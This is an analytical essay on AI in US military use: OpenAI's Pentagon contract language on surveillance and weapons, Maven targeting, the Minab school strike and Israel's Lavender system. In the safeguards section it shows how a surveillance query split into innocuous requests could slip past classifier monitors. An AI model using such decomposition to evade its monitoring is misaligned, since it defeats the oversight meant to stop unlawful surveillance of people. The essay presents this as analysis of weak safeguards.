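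The clause on police work has the same weakness. It bars using the model for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The 1878 act generally keeps soldiers from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. If a president lawfully sent troops into an American city under another statute, they could apparently use the model there.

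OpenAI may have thought the law forbade more than it does. The company wrote that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. When someone on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security work, replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on purchases of such data. Laperruque inferred from the Anthropic dispute that if the Pentagon rejected a ban on mass domestic surveillance because it wanted every lawful use allowed, it presumably thinks some of it is lawful.

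### The March amendment and the mosque query

The first of the two new sentences bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, which begins "for the avoidance of doubt", the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

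The new sentences are a real improvement because they name purchased data. They also omit the word "mass", so on a plain reading they protect even a single American. The Pentagon may not have meant to concede that much. Military counterintelligence officers lawfully investigate individual Americans they suspect of spying, and a literal ban would stop them from using the model in those cases. A judge might therefore interpret the ban more narrowly.

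Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, suggested a test in which someone asks the system who went to a particular mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. Suppose an analyst at a military command has purchased phone locations and travel bookings. The model finds 140 phones that were at the mosque on a Friday, matches them to names, and returns six people who had booked trips to New York. Most people would call that surveillance of Americans, and it selects them by where they worship.

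Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thought the amendment was an improvement but said "intentionally" left the government a lot of room. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI made a similar complaint to The Intercept. They are right about data purchases, which can bring in Americans' records incidentally.

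The Pentagon could rely less on the two words to defend the query itself. An analyst who names a mosque in Oklahoma intends to learn about the people who go there and must expect many of them to be Americans. The Pentagon's best reply would be that the analyst was looking for one foreign visitor and that everyone else was incidental. A court might accept that for the 134 people the search discarded, but would be less likely to accept it for a report that named the other six.

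The published clauses don't define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring". If "surveillance" has its FISA meaning, searching a purchased file is not surveillance. Carson argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" could both imply watching someone over a period, so a single query about past events would be neither. But the second sentence lists the "use" of purchased data among the ways of doing what it forbids. Purchased records mostly show where people have already been, so that phrase would have little effect if tracking had to happen in real time. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect, which favours OpenAI. Under that reading, six months of one phone's movements would almost certainly count as tracking, but data covering one Friday and one plane ticket might not.

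"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean only that the ban is compatible with those laws, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that they already prohibit. Under the second reading, the Pentagon could run the mosque query unless a court found that the query, or the purchase behind it, broke the law. The Pentagon's own statements support this reading. It had insisted for months that it would accept no limits beyond the law, and one of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". But the February text already required the Pentagon to obey the same laws, so under this reading the amendment would add nothing. Parties don't usually amend a contract within three days without intending to change it, so a court would more likely treat the amendment as a limit beyond existing law.

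Carson also found it odd that the second sentence says "the Department understands" when "this limitation prohibits" would have been simpler and stronger. This seems the weakest of the criticisms, because a judge would probably hold the Pentagon to an understanding it had put in writing. The phrase could do more harm inside the Pentagon, where a later general counsel might decide that the Department now understands the limitation differently.

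The amendment also doesn't cover everyone in the mosque. The surveillance statutes define a "US person" mainly as a citizen or lawful permanent resident, so a graduate student in Tulsa on a temporary visa is usually not covered, and an analyst could limit the query to such students. The Pentagon might also argue that a list of phone identifiers isn't "identifiable information" until someone adds names, although adding names is the purpose of this query.

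Based on the published wording, OpenAI would have a reasonable chance of persuading a judge that the mosque query broke the contract, but it would first have to notice the query and take its own customer to court over classified facts. The worshippers are not parties to the contract, probably could not enforce it, and would be unlikely to find out about the query. Unless OpenAI sues, the Pentagon's lawyers decide which reading of the contract its analysts follow.

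### The weapons clause

OpenAI summarizes its policy as a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Its contract with the Pentagon is narrower, forbidding the Pentagon to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which does not generally require a person to approve each attack. The clause would therefore stop a model from choosing targets for a weapon that the Pentagon had approved only for targets an operator selects. But it apparently would not stop a model from directing a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's senior review or received a waiver. OpenAI could point to its public summary, but a court would normally apply the contract. The contract's next sentence requires testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous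 systems, as the directive already did.

In response to the worry that the Pentagon might loosen its policy, OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the text does not date the "Department policy" that may require human control. This could matter soon, because a revision of the directive has already been ordered. OpenAI would argue that both sides had the 2023 version in mind, while the Pentagon would argue that a policy means the policy in force at the time. An unpublished clause may settle the question.

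None of this applies to targeting support. In the invented case of Karim, a model that translates the message, pinpoints the old mill and writes the target file does not direct a weapon. The contract also forbids the system to "assume other high-stakes decisions" that require a human's approval, but when a model recommends Karim as a target, an officer still decides whether to approve the strike. The officer could approve fifty such files in an hour without breaching the published clauses.

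OpenAI was more open about this in July, when it published principles for its national security work. It wrote that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", but that systems that automate substantial parts of targeting need "heightened scrutiny". Under the principles, reviewers should ask how close a system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it. OpenAI does not require a person to approve each action, provided that people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use.

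OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work. Unlike the published contract clauses, the principles count "analysis" as a form of surveillance, although OpenAI objects to it mainly when it is "unauthorized or unconstrained". OpenAI wrote the principles and can change them. They describe what the company will support, but the Pentagon's rights still depend on the contract.

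### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

Along with the amendment, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Serving them would require a new agreement. This restricts who may use the model, regardless of the task.

This exclusion is much easier to enforce than a ban on surveillance, because OpenAI can refuse to open accounts for the NSA without judging individual queries. It also keeps the model away from the NSA's stores of intercepted communications, the largest held by any agency, and from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought phone location data. Laperruque criticizes much else in the agreement but considers the exclusion meaningful.

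It is less clear whether the exclusion is in the contract. The two sentences OpenAI quoted do not contain it. Carson told The Intercept he did not believe it was there, because the exclusion would keep the model out of urgent analysis for the war with Iran. Carson is not a neutral witness, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But Rozenshtein also said a real exclusion would be in the contract and not just in a tweet.

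Even a binding exclusion would not cover a lot of intelligence work, because combatant commands and the armed services have their own intelligence staffs. US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from the Muslim prayer app, is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency. An analyst there could run the mosque query without the NSA's help.

Laperruque asked what happens in a joint task force, where staff from intelligence agencies work alongside other military personnel. An NSA officer there could ask an Army captain to put a question to the model. The account belongs to the Army, so OpenAI's records would show a permitted customer. The captain could also do this for a colleague elsewhere, and the answer would reach the NSA as an ordinary report. To close this gap, the contract would have to forbid requests on an excluded agency's behalf and require users to record whom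 they are working for, but the published text does neither.

The NSA's leadership makes the boundary even harder to maintain. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), the nominee to run the agency listed NSA director and commander of US Cyber Command among the roles that come with the job. Cyber Command is a combatant command, and Poulson has reported on an OpenAI contract with it. One officer could therefore lead both an organisation that is allowed to use OpenAI's models and one that isn't, so separate chains of command can't be relied on to enforce the rule. This doesn't show that anyone has evaded it.

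The exclusion may also be temporary. Mulligan wrote in March that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". In August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, so the official may have had testing in mind as well as everyday use.

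A planned contract between the NSA and Anthropic took a different approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that it would let the agency keep using Anthropic's models, but not on Americans' data. The newspaper also reported that the contract did not contain the phrase "any lawful use" and that the White House wanted it to serve as a model for other companies. The data limit would cover the mosque query no matter which unit ran it or why. It would be harder to apply than excluding customers, because the NSA's files mix Americans' messages with foreigners' and someone would have to separate them first.

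### The safeguards outside the wording

Besides citing the contract's clauses, OpenAI argues that other AI companies reduced their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI kept several layers of protection. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's inability to monitor or enforce its two limits. A narrower promise may protect people better than a broad one if the provider can check compliance only with the narrower one.

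The first layer restricts where the model runs. OpenAI provides it only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. The company says that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on such a device. This is mostly true of a fast-moving drone whose radio link an enemy may jam. But a slower drone with a working connection could send a picture to a server, wait two seconds and receive an instruction to attack one of the vehicles in it. Cloud-only access therefore makes fully autonomous weapons less practical but does not rule them out.

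Cloud access is also enough for almost everything that leads up to a strike, so keeping the model off the aircraft does not prevent this work. A model in a data centre can search the intercepts for Karim, work out where he will be on Thursday and fill in the target file. People can then send the coordinates to an aircraft with no AI aboard.

The second layer is what OpenAI calls its safety stack, meaning the training, filters and monitoring around the model. It includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. OpenAI says it can run and update these classifiers itself and so "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. Part of the safety stack did not yet exist when OpenAI signed the contract, since Fortune reported in March that the company would enforce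 its limits partly through technical systems it had yet to build.

A classifier could probably catch the mosque query as Carson worded it, because it names both a place of worship and an American city. The query would be harder to catch if the analyst's software split it into separate requests. The first might be for the phone identifiers that appear within 50 metres of a set of coordinates, and the second for which of those identifiers match a list of bookings. Each would look like routine database work. Violations of the weapons clause would be even harder to detect, because the text of a request seldom shows whether a policy requires human control of the weapon that will eventually be used.

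OpenAI's staff are the third layer. The company promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government on site and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The Intercept later obtained a contract document dated 27 February that allows the engineers to go to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". An engineer who works in a command for months may learn more about how people use the model than a classifier would show. But under the document, the engineers' job is to help officials install and use the system, so they would be checking on the same people they are there to help. There also can't be many of these engineers in a department with more than two million service members.

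The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the same document before releasing it, so readers can't tell whether it gives OpenAI real powers of inspection or very few. OpenAI's later statements are more modest than its claim in February. In its July principles, OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) states that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it", and offers $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies that do. These statements don't contradict the promise to verify, since a company can check its own contract without overseeing a government, but they suggest that OpenAI has become less keen to police its customer.

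The last protection is termination, which OpenAI says it could use if the government broke the agreement, "as with any contract". Tillipman pointed out that government contracts are unusual because a supplier generally can't terminate when the government is in breach. OpenAI may have negotiated stronger termination rights. Its award is an Other Transaction Agreement, which, as Poulson explains, falls outside the ordinary federal purchasing regulations. Even with a clear right to terminate, the company would need proof of a breach. If it terminated over the mosque query and a court then accepted the Pentagon's reading of "tracking", it could owe damages.

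### When a filter blocks a lawful request

The contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. These terms can conflict. For instance, the published clauses allow a model to write Karim's target file, but a classifier that OpenAI trained to stop models from directing weapons might block the file because the classifier can't detect whether a person will review it. Tillipman asked which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use, which the published text does not specify.

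The Pentagon seems to have anticipated early that OpenAI's model might refuse some requests. In a contract document released to The Intercept, it asked for a version of the model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language, and the Pentagon denies that the clause is in the final contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes evidence that makes the document's status less clear. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the same amendment.

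OpenAI's account may still be right. If so, the company held on to its control over when its models refuse requests, which is a better safeguard than much of the contract's wording. Either way, the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse.

OpenAI's control over the safety stack also gives it a power that the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic had. Anthropic could not change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, but OpenAI runs its own classifiers and can update them, so it could in principle begin blocking a type of request overnight. In September the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon treat a supplier's limits as a security risk, partly because the department could not be sure that Claude would perform. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI. Under the White House memorandum of June, a stricter classifier might also count as a material change that needs the government's approval.

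If the Pentagon and OpenAI disagree about a blocked request, the Pentagon is therefore in the stronger position. Altman seems to have accepted this. He told employees on 3 March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI has not publicised any restrictions comparable to OpenAI's.

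Google followed in late April, amending an existing contract to allow "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the agreement as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but other reports suggest that it mentions both. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The conflicting reports could all be accurate if the agreement mentions the two uses without binding the Pentagon to avoid them.

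Google and OpenAI differ most clearly in who controls the safeguards. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, and Turner complained that it "can't veto usage". OpenAI's surveillance clauses may prove weak in court, but its published terms allow it to keep a filter that the Pentagon dislikes. Google did withdraw in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can therefore refuse to build a particular weapon even if its general contract gives it no say over how customers use its models.

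Fortune (2026) reported in May that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar "any lawful purpose" terms. The documents that The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI contain no section on system oversight like the one in OpenAI's contract. This is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet handed over Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks.

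OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google settled for looser ones two months later. This makes OpenAI's safeguards less useful in practice, because if its classifier blocks the mosque query, an analyst with access to several models can put the same question to Gemini or Grok.

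## Language models in the Maven Smart System

American commanders can now use models from OpenAI and xAI through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that previously ran Claude, which the Pentagon removed. Maven is the Pentagon's main software for combining intelligence and managing targets. Staff can use it to follow a target from the first satellite image to the damage report, so a provider whose model runs inside Maven can hardly support the analysis without also supporting the targeting.

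### Growth since 2017

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on software to pick out objects in the footage but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project still produces image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays their results along with much other information, and "Maven" here means that platform.

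CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public account of Maven. It reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. He linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

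### From sensor to strike

Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepts and documents. Image-recognition models, which are not language models, search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst can then confirm or correct the label.

The software places these detections on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Staff used to consult separate terminals and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

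A user can select a detection as a possible target, but many targets come from a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps records of thousands of potential sites, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. Maven compares these records with newer information and can suggest which sites to attack.

Next, an algorithm proposes aircraft, ships or other units for the strike and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. Military lawyers review the nominated target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Staff can order the attack from the same screen, watch it through the sensors and assess the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems.

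### What a language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe a tool for analysing documents users upload, assistants that can draw on an organisation's own data, and a no-code tool for building functions that use a language model. A model also helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

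Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A 2023 Palantir demonstration shows an analyst asking about the battlefield in ordinary English and getting proposed plans, but the company was still planning those features at the time.

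These accounts are good evidence that models in Maven summarise reports, answer questions about data and suggest what to do next. None of them shows a model writing a target file. A tool that works on any uploaded documents could presumably draft one, such as the file on Karim in the invented case.

Anonymous sources go further. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, says Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two people familiar with the system's use said combining Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) says commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon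 is reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal.

These reports mostly describe Maven and Claude together, which makes it easy to credit Claude with what older software did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes this, noting that Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as an interface that coordinates other parts of the system and does not directly recommend targets.

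Defense One's account fits the documents better. But an interface can still affect what a commander attacks. If a planner asks for the most urgent missile sites near the coast, a model may pass the request to other software and then summarise the results. A site it describes as "probably inactive" will get less attention than one it describes as "active", even if another program made the list. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The figures come without a stated method, but if they are roughly right, language models are doing more than administrative work.

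### One product for supplies and air strikes

Maven is both logistics and targeting software, so a provider could not separate the two uses with rules that permit its model in some products and forbid it in others. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps message describes Maven as supporting "all Joint functions". Its data include troop records, the state of supplies and drone video. Stanley said in September that the next job was to connect supply chains all the way back to procurement.

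An officer might ask Maven which ships in the Gulf have at least ten cruise missiles and enough fuel for three days. A supply officer needs the answer to schedule a delivery, and a strike planner needs it to match missiles to targets. Both may type the same words into the same program. If the provider bans its model from Maven to avoid supporting the strike, it also stops the model from helping to schedule the delivery.

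The problem has grown as Maven has replaced other software. When the Pentagon used separate systems, a provider could in principle have supplied a few and refused the rest. Since 1 October, Marine units covered by the new licence have been able to get accounts for authorised staff at every level. Users can also build new functions themselves, so a contract's list of approved functions could soon be out of date.

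A workable rule would have to apply to specific tasks within Maven. For example, it could forbid a model from adding entries to a target list or changing their order. Palantir could label each request with the part of the program that sent it, and a contract could require those labels. But the same summary of a site can go into a general intelligence report and later into a target file, so the labels would identify only some of the work that supports targeting.

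### The Maduro raid and the Iran campaign

The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude through Palantir in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. The model's role is not publicly known. It could have helped locate Maduro, or summarised documents on the layout of a building. CSIS refers only to an unspecified Palantir system, so the software may not have been Maven.

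Anthropic and the government also gave different accounts of what happened afterwards. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official's claim that the Anthropic executive's question to Palantir had implied disapproval, because people had been shot. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters, and said that neither of Anthropic's two limits related to current operations. The company apparently did not think supporting such a raid would breach them.

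The evidence on Iran is better. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February, and Stanley later said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to CSIS, Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to then. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name them. Anthropic's lawsuit cited press reports that the Pentagon had used its tools in the attack, which is consistent with the company's account that it could see little on classified networks.

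One widely repeated figure needs caution. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and that Grok generated 2,000 of them. Cooper's count was 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day, so if forces engaged 5,000 targets in the first four days, they engaged only about 500 in the next eight. The Grok figure is also hard to reconcile with CSIS's account of which companies' models Maven used at the time.

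### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by about 2016 and a play area by 2017. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

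According to later reports, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the old record survived because nobody had linked that tool to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. In a letter, Senator Kaine complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after the analyst's warning (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). Some reviews therefore took place, but they did not correct the record.

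According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged outdated intelligence for re-verification, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If so, another automatic warning would not be enough, and the software would have to block a target nomination until someone had dealt with the warning.

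In September, Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the military's internal review that gave Maven a larger part in the failure. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. According to the account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, Maven recommended attacking it on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

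This is consistent with the March finding of human error. People failed to update the record, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. None of these accounts says that Claude read the school's record or recommended the strike. A different language model relying on the same database would probably have made no difference.

The full findings were still unpublished on 23 October, although investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Cooper had said in May that the school stood on an active missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). An active base would help explain the military's interest in the area, but it would not change the fact that the building was a school.

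### How much time people have for each target

"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in a March video, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). No public evidence from the Iran campaign contradicts this. But the statement leaves out how long people spent on each decision and what they checked. The Pentagon hasn't published how many people reviewed targets or how long their reviews took, so outsiders can only estimate.

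US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. They hit about 1,000 on the first day, about 4,500 more by 11 March (roughly 410 a day), and about 290 a day over the remaining 26 days. Reviewing a target may have taken longer than 4.2 minutes, because many teams could have been reviewing different targets at once.

A single three-star commander who personally approved all 342 targets in a 16-hour day would have had 2.8 minutes for each, with no time for anything else. Four commanders sharing the work would have had about 11 minutes per target. If they approved targets in groups, they might have spent much less time on any one site.

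A military exercise gives some idea of the staff time. CSIS quotes an assessment that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Suppose each cell had to handle 342 targets a day and everybody worked 12 hours:

| Staff | Hours of work available | Staff time per target |
|---|---:|---:|
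| 2,000 | 24,000 | 70 hours |
| 20 | 240 | 42 minutes |

The comparison shows how much human attention an army could remove if it used the whole efficiency gain to cut staff. The 42 minutes is not an estimate of what happened in Iran, since Central Command surely had more than 20 people working on targets. Some of the lost hours would be tedious copying between computers, but during others somebody might have noticed a sign of civilian use, such as a playground.

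Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, twenty people dividing the targets among themselves would have 72 seconds for each one. Commanders could discard most of the targets without striking them, but someone would still have to decide which to discard.

For the first day of the war, the time spent reviewing targets beforehand matters more. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who said human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. One team checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours without a break would have less than three minutes for each, while 20 teams dividing the targets would have nearly an hour for each.

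The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. By 11 March they had together hit about 8,900 targets. If "thousands" meant 9,000 hours, they spent an average of about one hour per target, or less if the lists included many sites that neither country attacked. Some of the targets they hit may have been identified only after the war began.

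These averages don't prove that proper review was impossible, because an hour is enough to compare a new satellite photograph with an old one and search for the address online. The school was also a fixed site that had been in military records for years, so the military had far longer than the final 48 hours to find the mistake. But three people familiar with US vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated checks because of the speed and scale of the campaign. An average of an hour per site is also consistent with some sites getting only a few minutes.

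The Decoder explains that target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional under the formal procedure. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab.

### Whether targeting support spares civilians

Many military mistakes happen because one person lacks information that another has. The best argument for using language models in targeting is that they can read far more of the file than a tired analyst and compare it with sources the analyst would not have time to open. The strike on the school in Minab supports this argument. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike, and that AI would have been unlikely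 to make the same error.

Some targeting experts want software to compare every proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Central Command seems to have partly agreed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command tightened its procedures after the strike and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence.

Maven could also give people more time to think if they no longer have to spend 97% of their time gathering data. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but CSIS's strongest figures are about speed and staff numbers. The 18th Airborne exercise does not show that 20 people made fewer mistakes about civilians than 2,000 had.

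In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old and concern image recognition, so they are weak evidence about language models or about analysts who use Maven and correct its labels. But no published comparison shows that pairing analysts with Maven reduces civilian deaths.

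Such a comparison will be hard to make. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) describes how the administration has reversed progress on procedures for preventing and responding to civilian harm. Staff who investigate civilian deaths produce much of the information needed to test whether AI has reduced them.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the benefits of better analysis can disappear when the military uses it to go faster. People tend to trust a confident recommendation, especially if the software hides where the information came from, and a high tempo leaves them less time to question it. Woodcock and Dorsey see delays in the process as useful because they give staff time to have doubts, check sources and consider the law.

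Striking more targets can also lead to more mistakes, even at a lower error rate. CSIS says Maven helped the United States hit ten times as many targets on the war's first day as would previously have been possible. Suppose the military used an older system to strike 100 sites in a day and got 2% of them wrong, or two mistakes. With a new system that halved the error rate but allowed 1,000 strikes, it would make ten. If the military would eventually have struck the same 1,000 sites with the older system, the new one would reduce mistakes overall, and a faster campaign might even end sooner. But Klare reports that Maven can review the damage and produce new target lists within minutes, so its speed may also add targets.

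Lawfare published an argument that the real problem is the Pentagon's practices, not AI. It cites a 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, including seven children, after a misidentification. The argument seems right about Minab, where an organisation with slower software could have bombed the same school. It also means nobody can judge the software apart from the staff and rules around it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

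The argument that a model makes targeting more accurate is strongest when the model checks targets that people have already proposed, and weakest when it helps them propose more. In Maven, an analyst can use the same question-answering tool for both, asking it for evidence that a building is a school or for 50 more buildings like the last one.

### Why a ban on fully autonomous weapons permits this

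Maven suggests a target, and a person approves it. The missiles that hit Minab were Tomahawks, which fly to a location that someone chose in advance. If the published accounts are right, the strike involved an automated recommendation and too much trust in it, but no fully autonomous weapon. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI set on autonomous weapons therefore do not cover the work Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign.

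Peter Asaro, the arms control campaigner, made a similar point to Scientific American about Israeli software that reportedly produced long target lists for people to approve. "You've automated, essentially, the targeting element," Asaro said, even though the software falls outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. A ban based on that definition requires a person to make the final choice but sets no standard for how they make it or how long they take.

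More reliable models would meet Dario Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons, but they would not solve this problem. The school's record listed it as a military site, so a model that read the record correctly would still have identified the school as one.

A provider that wanted to prevent another strike like the one on the school in Minab would need a rule on targeting support itself. It could require, for example, that its model rank a site for attack only if someone had checked the site against images from the past 30 days. That check would probably have revealed the school, since the military's images were reportedly seven years old. The Pentagon would object that a software company was setting the conditions for a military operation. On a classified network, the provider would also have to trust the Pentagon to follow the rule.

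## Lavender and target lists in Gaza

Lavender, a system Israeli intelligence used in the Gaza war, works from records of people, whereas Maven mostly works from records of places. The military had no particular reason to suspect most of those people. Lavender reportedly scored almost every resident of the Gaza Strip on how closely they resembled known militants, and in the first weeks of the war officers treated people with high scores as bombing targets. Lavender isn't a language model, and the Israeli military developed it for its own use, but its technique is ordinary pattern analysis, which providers often permit intelligence agencies to do. The technique did not change when officers used the scores as a target list.

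Most of what outsiders know about the Lavender system comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published on 3 April 2024. The investigation draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Israeli military disputes their account.

### How Lavender scored people

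According to the officers, the software received data on known members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It learned which characteristics they shared, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.

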